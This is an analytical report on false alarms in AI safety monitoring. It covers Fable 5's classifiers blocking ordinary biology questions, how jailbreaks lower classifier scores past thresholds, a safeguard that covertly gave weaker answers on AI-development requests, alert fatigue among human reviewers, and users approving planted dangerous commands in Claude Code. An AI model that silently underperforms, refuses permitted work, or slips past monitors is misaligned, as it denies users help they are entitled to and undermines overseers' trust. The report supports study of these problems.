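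The figure also depends on session length, which Anthropic did not give with it. If flags are independent, the earlier rate of 0.05% per exchange would flag 4.9% of sessions with 100 exchanges. In sessions of six exchanges, flagging 5% would take a rate of 0.85% per exchange, 17 times as high. The launch figure alone therefore can't show how much more often Fable 5's classifiers flag a typical exchange.

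A small group of users may also get most of the flags, which an average wouldn't show. At a rate of 4%, one user in 25 could have every session flagged while the rest have none flagged.

The evidence suggests that false alarms are concentrated among certain users. Mike Famulare, a research scientist, reported that the names of connected tools and the words in the standing instructions could trigger the classifier, whatever the user had asked. His report was published on a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), so it is only a lead. But it would explain the blocked first messages, because tool names and standing instructions accompany everything a user sends, even a greeting. Someone with a genomics tool installed could then get a false alarm in every session.

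Outside evaluators also found rates that varied widely by subject. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results:

| Material | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long agent tasks) | About 35% |
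| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates are all consistent with the figure of under 5%, because benchmarks contain far more science than ordinary sessions do, and an agent task gives the classifiers many more chances to act than a short chat does.

### The safety margin

Anthropic calls the deliberate overblocking a safety margin. The classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous, that could serve either attack or defence, or that are probably harmless but carry a small chance of harm. If 1,000 requests each have a 2% chance of being harmful, blocking them all stops about 20 harmful requests and 980 harmless ones. Anthropic says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

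The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous requests score at least 80, and a jailbreak can lower a score by 20 points. A dangerous request disguised to score 60 would get past a threshold of 75 but not a threshold of 50. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 50 and 75. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June only unblocked requests within the margin, not the most harmful uses.

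After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security), exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
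| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The share of flags that are false alarms depends on which of these blocks count as mistakes. Suppose that of 1,000 flags, 100 fall on criminals writing malware, 300 on authorised penetration testers, 400 on harmless low-risk work and 200 on benign work (ordinary debugging and patching). If only the flags on benign work count as false alarms, 20% of the flags are false. Including the low-risk work raises this to 60%, and including the penetration testers as well raises it to 90%.

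Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" varies. *Redeploying Fable 5* applies it to blocks inside the margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which reports safety tests, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which would exclude anything blocked on purpose.

If a false alarm means a flag on something harmless, a deliberate block inside the margin is still a false alarm. If the definition depended on the company's intentions instead, a company could lower its false-positive rate by banning more. Distinguishing policy from error still helps in finding a remedy, because a classifier that mistakes debugging for hacking needs better training, while one that correctly applies an overbroad rule needs a narrower rule.

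### A test with 120 exam questions

The best public illustration of this difference is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unaffiliated test from June 2026. The testers took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and put each question to Fable 5 separately through Claude Code. The model only had to reply with a letter. A program sorted the results into answers and policy errors, so no one had to judge whether a reply was a refusal. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

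| Subject | Blocked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36% to 80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |
| All questions | 43 of 120 (36%) | 28% to 45% |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked, among others, a question about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover after intense exercise. By comparison, the chemical-weapons classifiers that Anthropic tested in 2025 flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions.

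The total of 36% depends on the mix of subjects. All 43 blocks came from the four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine, which supplied half the questions. The safeguards blocked 72% of the questions in those subjects and none of the others, so the total is half of 72%. If only 5% of the questions had come from those subjects, the total would have been about 3.6%. The confidence interval for the total accounts only for chance variation in which questions were selected within this mix.

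The testers stress that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but this difference could easily be luck. If both subjects had the same true block rate, all four unblocked questions would fall in a single subject about 10% of the time.

Most of the 43 blocks are false alarms caused by policy, although the testers describe the pattern as a misfire by a classifier that can't tell ordinary teaching from research. Anthropic had announced at launch that most biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8, and it later wrote that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. The classifier blocked 15 biology questions and no philosophy questions, so it recognised the subject quite well. The result for computer security also fits this explanation, since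 Anthropic's categories list education and textbook knowledge as permitted.

The test used isolated questions, so it can't measure how often harmless sessions are flagged. It also doesn't show whether a harmless history makes a biology question less likely to be flagged, or whether one biology question would interrupt a long session about something else.

### The cost of a fallback

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, and results on exam questions support this. Vals AI, which tests models on practical and academic tasks, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. The safeguards therefore flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, and the fallback recovered nearly all the lost marks. On Vals AI's overall index,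 counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so this average also hides a large effect on one subject.

Fallback seems to hurt performance more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, sometimes halfway through. The flagged tasks were probably about as hard as the rest, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% overall. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. A false alarm can therefore hurt performance most in long sessions, which also give the classifiers the most chances to raise one.

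Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a more direct comparison, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Logan Kelly of the software vendor Waxell reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working through a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards, and that the affected tasks had no cybersecurity content. Unless the gap is partly due to chance, the safeguards changed the outcome of at least one task in 20. They must have interrupted more tasks than that, because Opus 4.8 would have completed some of the flagged tasks anyway.

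The fallback model can also be easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build products, flagged requests to Fable 5 were refused unless the developer had switched on fallback. Hyrax warns that developers often forget to do so for retry buttons and for requests that continue after a tool call. In the exam test, each block came back as an error, and the testers point out that one such error can stop a larger job in which several agents are working together. Fallback creates a different problem for a company whose security policy approves only Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 may answer without anyone there noticing.

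### Hidden safeguards and unreported false alarms

A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed the safeguard that caused the most anger. The model would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

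That estimate has the same weakness as the figure of under 5%. It equals three in 10,000 requests overall, but if AI developers' requests of this kind made up 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard could have affected 30% of those requests. Sessions with a hidden intervention would also have counted among the 95% with no fallback, since the safeguard did not switch models.

Hiding a safeguard makes its false alarms almost impossible to measure from outside. Suppose a student asks for help with a small training program and the classifier mistakes it for frontier research. The student gets a poor answer and concludes that the model is bad at this task or that the question was unclear. The student sees no flag to report and has no reason to try another model for that request. Anthropic would receive no complaints about false positives, whether the rate was 1% or 50%.

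Careful testers would also struggle to detect hidden blocks, because they would have to compare the quality of answers. The exam test could count visible blocks with a simple program. If the safeguard lowered success on some kind of task from 60% to 50%, testers would need nearly 400 tasks each with and without the safeguard to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need the model without the safeguard, which the public could not access.

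Secrecy has one advantage for the company. Attackers who see a notice learn which wording fails and can try another, but they learn less from a weak answer. However, secrecy also means that no honest user can tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can do.

Anthropic apologised the day after launch, told Goldman it had made the wrong tradeoff, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised system card, a fallback to an Opus model replaces the hidden interventions. Users could then see these flags and report any that were mistaken.

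### The reductions in August and September

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of permitted and forbidden content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It then asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

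The 85% cut in biology fallbacks also gives a rough idea of how many of the earlier flags were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. If it catches all the harmful and dual-use requests that the old one caught, at least about 85% of the old fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. The share of unnecessary flags would be lower if the new classifier lets some dangerous requests through.

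The benefit is very uneven. A patient asking about blood tests may never see a fallback again, while a toxicologist may see almost as many as before. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85% at the launch of Fable 5.1. This figure probably refers to the August improvement rather than a further one, because Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to the system card.

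Axios also reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. This does not necessarily mean that fewer sessions are interrupted. If a long session that would have triggered five fallbacks now triggers two, interventions fall by 60%, but the session still counts as flagged.

Part of the improvement in cybersecurity came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic also measured false alarms on defensive work, using a better benign set than most. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. It still blocked more than Opus 5, partly because Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a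 wider safety margin to match its greater hacking ability.

These sessions were hard negatives from real use, but the sample would not include a legitimate session that moves from patching a server to an authorised break-in test, because such a session is not purely defensive. It would also leave out ordinary programming unrelated to security, even though the July classifier raised more false alarms there and Terminal-Bench results suggest that Fable 5.1 was still losing points on it.

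### The case for an early release and the case against

Anthropic mainly argues that the alternative to broad filters was a later launch. It estimates that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. In the meantime, people in other fields could use the model, and biologists still had Opus 4.8. A wrongful fallback gives one user a somewhat worse answer, while help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Because these harms are so unequal, flagging can be worthwhile even if very few flags are correct.

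Three critics in Goldman's report dispute how much harm the safeguards do and who is harmed. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would be refused help or get a deliberately worse model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else's use of it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the hidden safeguard strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly.

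Lambert argued that the visible filters could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and consistent in doing so. Lambert attributed the damage to the hidden limits. On this view, a company can impose many false alarms on its users without losing their trust, provided it tells them each time.

The case for the visible filters depends on the alternative. Biologists lost little compared with a delayed launch, but compared with a launch under the August rules, they lost about two months of access for everyday biology questions, including nearly three weeks when nobody had the model. Anthropic says those rules took several weeks of work, so launching with them would probably have meant making everyone wait. It could have shortened the wait by starting on the rules sooner, though it had already doubled the number of staff working on the cybersecurity safeguards in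 the month before launch.

Lost trust can also distort later measurements. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Suppose 100 users each have the same number of sessions, and four of them get a false alarm in every session while the other 96 never get one. The session false-alarm rate is 4%. If three of those four users leave, the rate falls to about 1%, although the classifier has not changed.

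## Alarms in hospitals and security operations centres

When a monitor sends its flags to human reviewers, its usefulness depends on how well they judge those flags. No published study seems to have measured how false alarms affect people who review flagged AI conversations. The nearest evidence comes from hospital staff, computer security analysts, air traffic controllers and laboratory volunteers. The volunteers usually respond less to alarms that are often false. Studies of people at work give mixed results, and few checked whether anyone missed a real danger.

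### Monitor alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

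Four nurse scientists then used stored heart tracings and other signals to check 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. Pairs of them independently checked 300 of the alarms and agreed on 95%. The nurse scientists judged 88.8% of all 12,671 alarms false, including 32% of those for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal without treatment, and 97% of those for one kind of slow heartbeat. Brushing teeth could produce a tracing that looked like a deadly rhythm.

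The study's results table lists 88.8% as a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false. Calculating a false-positive rate also requires a count of the harmless moments when the monitor could have raised an alarm. The patients spent 48,173 hours on the monitors, or about 17.3 million ten-second periods. If nearly all of those periods were free of the six rhythms and each false alarm fell in a different one, the false-positive rate was about 0.06% per period. So about nine in ten of a monitor's alarms can be false even when it raises a false alarm in only about one of every 1,500 harmless periods.

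The false alarms were also concentrated in a few patients. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the leads, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. But that patient doesn't explain the high rate of false alarms, because even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms were of no use either. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode automatically. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Including false alarms, about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms called for treatment.

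Drew and colleagues measured how many alarms staff were exposed to, but not how staff responded. They describe a patient who died in another hospital after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no one on duty remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death, but a single case cannot show how much the risk grows with each extra false alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that evidence on the size of this relationship is lacking, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

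### Warnings that doctors override

Drug-prescribing software records what doctors do with each warning, so it gives better evidence of how people respond to alerts. An earlier review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why doctors override warnings. One is overload, in which people get too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

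Over three and a half years, software at a network of clinics in and around New York showed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate among clinicians. The rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. For drug warnings, the effect of repeats was similar in size but no longer statistically significant after adjustment, partly because acceptance was already too close to zero to fall much.

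These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show that adding a reminder would make the same clinician accept fewer. Some of the pattern could also be arithmetic. The median was 3.2 reminders per visit, and a clinician who had time to act on the same number at every visit would accept a 24% smaller share of 4.2 reminders than of 3.2, without becoming less attentive. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more of the reminders, which is evidence against a simple overload explanation.

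Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Only one of the six new reminders they followed from introduction showed an early peak and then a decline. It was a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But in an earlier trial that asked doctors to recruit patients for research, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Evidence on the effect of the number of alerts also conflicts. Both the earlier review and a later study found no link between the number of drug warnings doctors received and the share they overrode.

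Overriding a warning can be correct, for example when a doctor knows that a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years. The study had no data on which overrides were appropriate, so it can't show whether the clinicians who overrode more also missed more real dangers.

In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey that measured only fatigue could therefore make a warning system look good even if staff ignored it.

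### False alarms and benign triggers in computer security

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One person said that one in 100 of those investigated was real, and another said 50 in 200.

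The 99% in the title is one analyst's remark, not a measurement. When asked what counted as a false positive, analysts distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers, which correctly detect what they were designed to detect, but in legitimate circumstances. For example, a tool may flag an outdated version of Java that a company knows about and keeps for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

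The boundary between benign triggers and false alarms isn't always clear. One analyst had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. These alarms were benign triggers if judged by the rule as written, because the words matched it exactly, but false alarms if judged by what the rule was meant to find, because no one had sent a database command.

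Fable 5's deliberate blocks on ordinary biology questions were benign triggers in this sense. A narrower rule can help people deal with such alarms, and so can information about the user or customer. One analyst avoided false alarms by knowing which days a customer worked, since a silent network on a Friday is normal in some countries.

Analysts also said that firms that monitor other companies' networks keep the number of alarms high because they tend to pass on anything suspicious. Missing an attack could bring a fine or make these firms look incompetent. Several analysts complained that tools don't explain their alarms, and one said that he could not respect an alarm without a reason. The interviews can't show how often analysts miss attacks. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through senior managers. An earlier interview study found that analysts did not consider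 false positives a major problem.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million alerts that network tools at one security operations centre produced over four years, or about 79,000 a day. They distinguish successful attacks and benign triggers from failed attacks, for which the alarm is correct but may need no response. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged 83% of the time whether an alarm showed a real problem, but they could rarely give a correct justification.

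Much recent research tries to reduce the number of alerts analysts have to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 on using AI to filter, rank, group and explain alerts. But a filter that removes alerts is itself a monitor. If it discards 95% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, analysts have far less to read but miss a tenth of the attacks that the original detection tool caught.

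### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

People tend to respond less often, or more slowly, to alarms that have often been false, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Experimenters can control how many alarms are false, which hospitals and security centres can't easily do. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they answered about a quarter of them. The other 10% of students answered either all the alarms or none.

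Probability matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If a missed danger is much worse than a wasted check, the best strategy is to answer every alarm. Matching misses three-quarters of the real dangers and still wastes time on false alarms.

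False alarms can also affect what people do when no alarm sounds. Researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance* and trusting its silence *reliance*. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no automatic aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

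The false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose aid raised false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, even in trials when no alarm sounded, apparently because they were checking the gauge themselves although their aid never missed a failure. They also told failures from normal readings less well than students with no aid, scoring 2.04 against 3.03 on a standard measure of this ability. The group whose aid missed failures scored 2.61.

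The students' scores fell mainly because they accepted 35% of the false alarms. They still responded to 93% of the true ones, compared with 96% for the perfect aid. Each group had only about eight people. Half of all trials contained a real failure, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when real failures are rare.

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, and it has proved hard to reduce.

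One reason is that people become less willing to report a target, even though they can see as well as before. Making them more willing also leads them to report more targets that aren't there, as happened in the "bad" feedback group in the 2025 study. That group did not measurably improve at telling targets from other objects. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, point out that targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

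### Controllers and drivers who were not affected

The cry-wolf effect doesn't appear everywhere. Air traffic control systems warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 such alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. They had often acted before the alert came.

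That last finding may explain the others. Controllers can see a conflict on radar without the alert, so even a controller who ignored every alert might keep the aircraft apart. The comparison also included only about 260 true alerts, or roughly 50 per facility, so a modest increase in missed alerts could have gone unnoticed.

The share of useless alerts in air traffic control can be much higher than 47%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were a nuisance. This category can include correct alerts that need no action. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts at a West African centre as false. The reassuring result at 47% may not hold when nearly every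 alert is false.

Driving experiments have had mixed results on whether frequent false alarms make drivers less likely to comply with warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The study also cites simulator experiments in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates, and others in which they complied less when false alarms were common. Like the controllers, people who can see the road may not need the warning.

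### People who review flagged conversations

Reviewers of flagged AI conversations have less information than air traffic controllers, who can see where the aircraft are. A reviewer usually can't tell whether a user is a toxicologist or a poisoner. Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right, whereas in the gauge experiment the screen flashed green or red after every trial. A reviewer who clears a dangerous user may never hear of it, and so can't easily learn how many flags are correct.

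Other differences could make reviewers less prone to fatigue. Alarms interrupt nurses and doctors during other work, whereas judging flags is the reviewer's main job. Reviewers can also take their time reading a conversation, while clinicians must answer a heart alarm within seconds. The findings about reliance may not apply to reviewers who see only flagged conversations, since they cannot check the ones the monitor passed. An experiment with approval prompts in a coding agent is closer to AI use, but approving an action is a different task from judging a conversation.

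Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous conversations with a precision of 8.3%. If reviewers matched their effort to that precision and gave serious attention to only 8.3% of flags, chosen at random, they would find about 7.5% of the dangerous conversations. This extrapolates well beyond the laboratory result of Bliss and colleagues, who tested alarms that were at least 25% true, and real reviewers can pick out suspicious conversations better than at random. But it shows that a monitor's recall may be a poor guide to how many dangers a company acts on.

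Reviewers also uphold false flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 flags are correct, and a reviewer judges 83% of both correct and false flags accurately, which was the overall accuracy in the study by Moosmann and colleagues. The reviewer upholds 83 correct flags and 1,683 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the upheld flags are correct. The reviewer has the same base-rate problem as the monitor, and a company that bans people on one reviewer's judgement would ban mostly harmless users. Requiring stronger evidence for a ban would protect harmless users but miss more of the dangerous ones.

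A more precise monitor would give reviewers fewer flags to read, and a larger share of the flagged conversations would be dangerous. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading as it does to visual search, that larger share should make reviewers less likely to miss a dangerous conversation.

A monitor that rereads a long conversation may also flag it repeatedly for the same reason. Repeats were common in the New York clinics, where clinicians who had already overridden a reminder overrode later repeats of it 88% of the time. For drug warnings, the figure was 99.9%. A reviewer who has cleared a novelist's questions about poison will probably clear the next flag on that conversation too, which is usually right but would be a mistake if the user had since moved on to something dangerous. Grouping all the flags from one session and marking what is new since the last review would give reviewers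 less to read while still showing them what had changed.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Companies publish little about how well their reviewers perform. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, user reports and action against accounts, but doesn't give the number of reviewers or any error rates. Anthropic's most relevant figures are its counts of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The earliest figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the others from its later updates.

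| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. This doesn't show that Anthropic's systems became three times as likely to make mistakes, because the success rate of appeals would also rise if reviewers became more lenient, if the company began banning people for different reasons, or if fewer people with hopeless cases appealed.

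The share of appeals that succeed covers only people who appealed, so it isn't a false-positive rate, which would cover all harmless users. It also doesn't show what share of bans were wrong, because it depends on how many wrongly banned people appeal and how often reviewers agree with them. The figures in the table below are worked backwards from the 42,000 bans overturned in early 2026, assuming that all of those bans were wrong.

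| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | All | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10 | Half | 840,000 | 7.4% |

All three cases fit the published figures. If the service had 200 million harmless accounts, the false-positive rate for bans would be 0.02% in the first case and 0.42% in the last. Neither rate would be the monitor's false-positive rate, because a ban may follow several flags and a review.

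Alert fatigue could make the appeal figures look better than they should. In early 2026, Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day, up from about 280 a day in the previous six months. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 180 hours a day. If tired reviewers rejected more good appeals, the number of overturned bans would fall, and an outsider might conclude that the company was making fewer mistakes.

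A company could measure its reviewers' accuracy directly by mixing conversations with known answers into their queue. If reviewers cleared ten of 100 planted dangerous conversations, their miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 17%. The company could then vary the share of false flags in the queue and see whether the miss rate changed. Planting dangerous conversations also makes them more common in the queue, which might keep reviewers alert, so the measured rate would apply to everyday work only if the company kept planting them. To estimate how many bans are wrong, the company could have other reviewers reassess a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, without knowing the first decision.

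## Approval prompts and automatic checks in Claude Code

A coding agent can delete files, change a company's servers or send data to the wrong place. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code therefore needed most users' approval before running commands. Almost all of these commands were harmless, and users approved almost all of them. In an experiment that included planted dangerous commands, users approved most of those too. Anthropic has since replaced most of the approval prompts with an automatic check. The check blocked 0.4% of employees' harmless actions in Anthropic's own test, and about 20% of harmless actions in an outside test built from ambiguous requests.

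Approval prompts affect users much like a monitor with a very high false-positive rate. They are not quite flags, because they appear for every action of certain kinds, without any check of whether the action is dangerous.

### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

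The approval rate alone can't prove that users are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. A 3% rejection rate would then mean that users reject about 30 times as many commands as are dangerous, presumably because many commands are unnecessary or not what they wanted. Plans are also easier to disagree with than single commands, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent had started proposing fewer unwanted commands.

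Surveys suggest that people check some requests more carefully than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. But 77% said they looked more closely when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves harmless read requests without looking but examines every deletion could approve 97% of requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones.

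In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even close review may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not what those commands will do to the user's files. Some approvals therefore come from users who read the prompt carefully but couldn't tell what the command would do.

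Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had switched to a mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A user who turns prompts off because too many requests were harmless loses the chance to stop a dangerous one.

### One dangerous command per tester

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, even if the tester approved it.

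The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full comparison:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A user reviewing every command alongside the check would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943.

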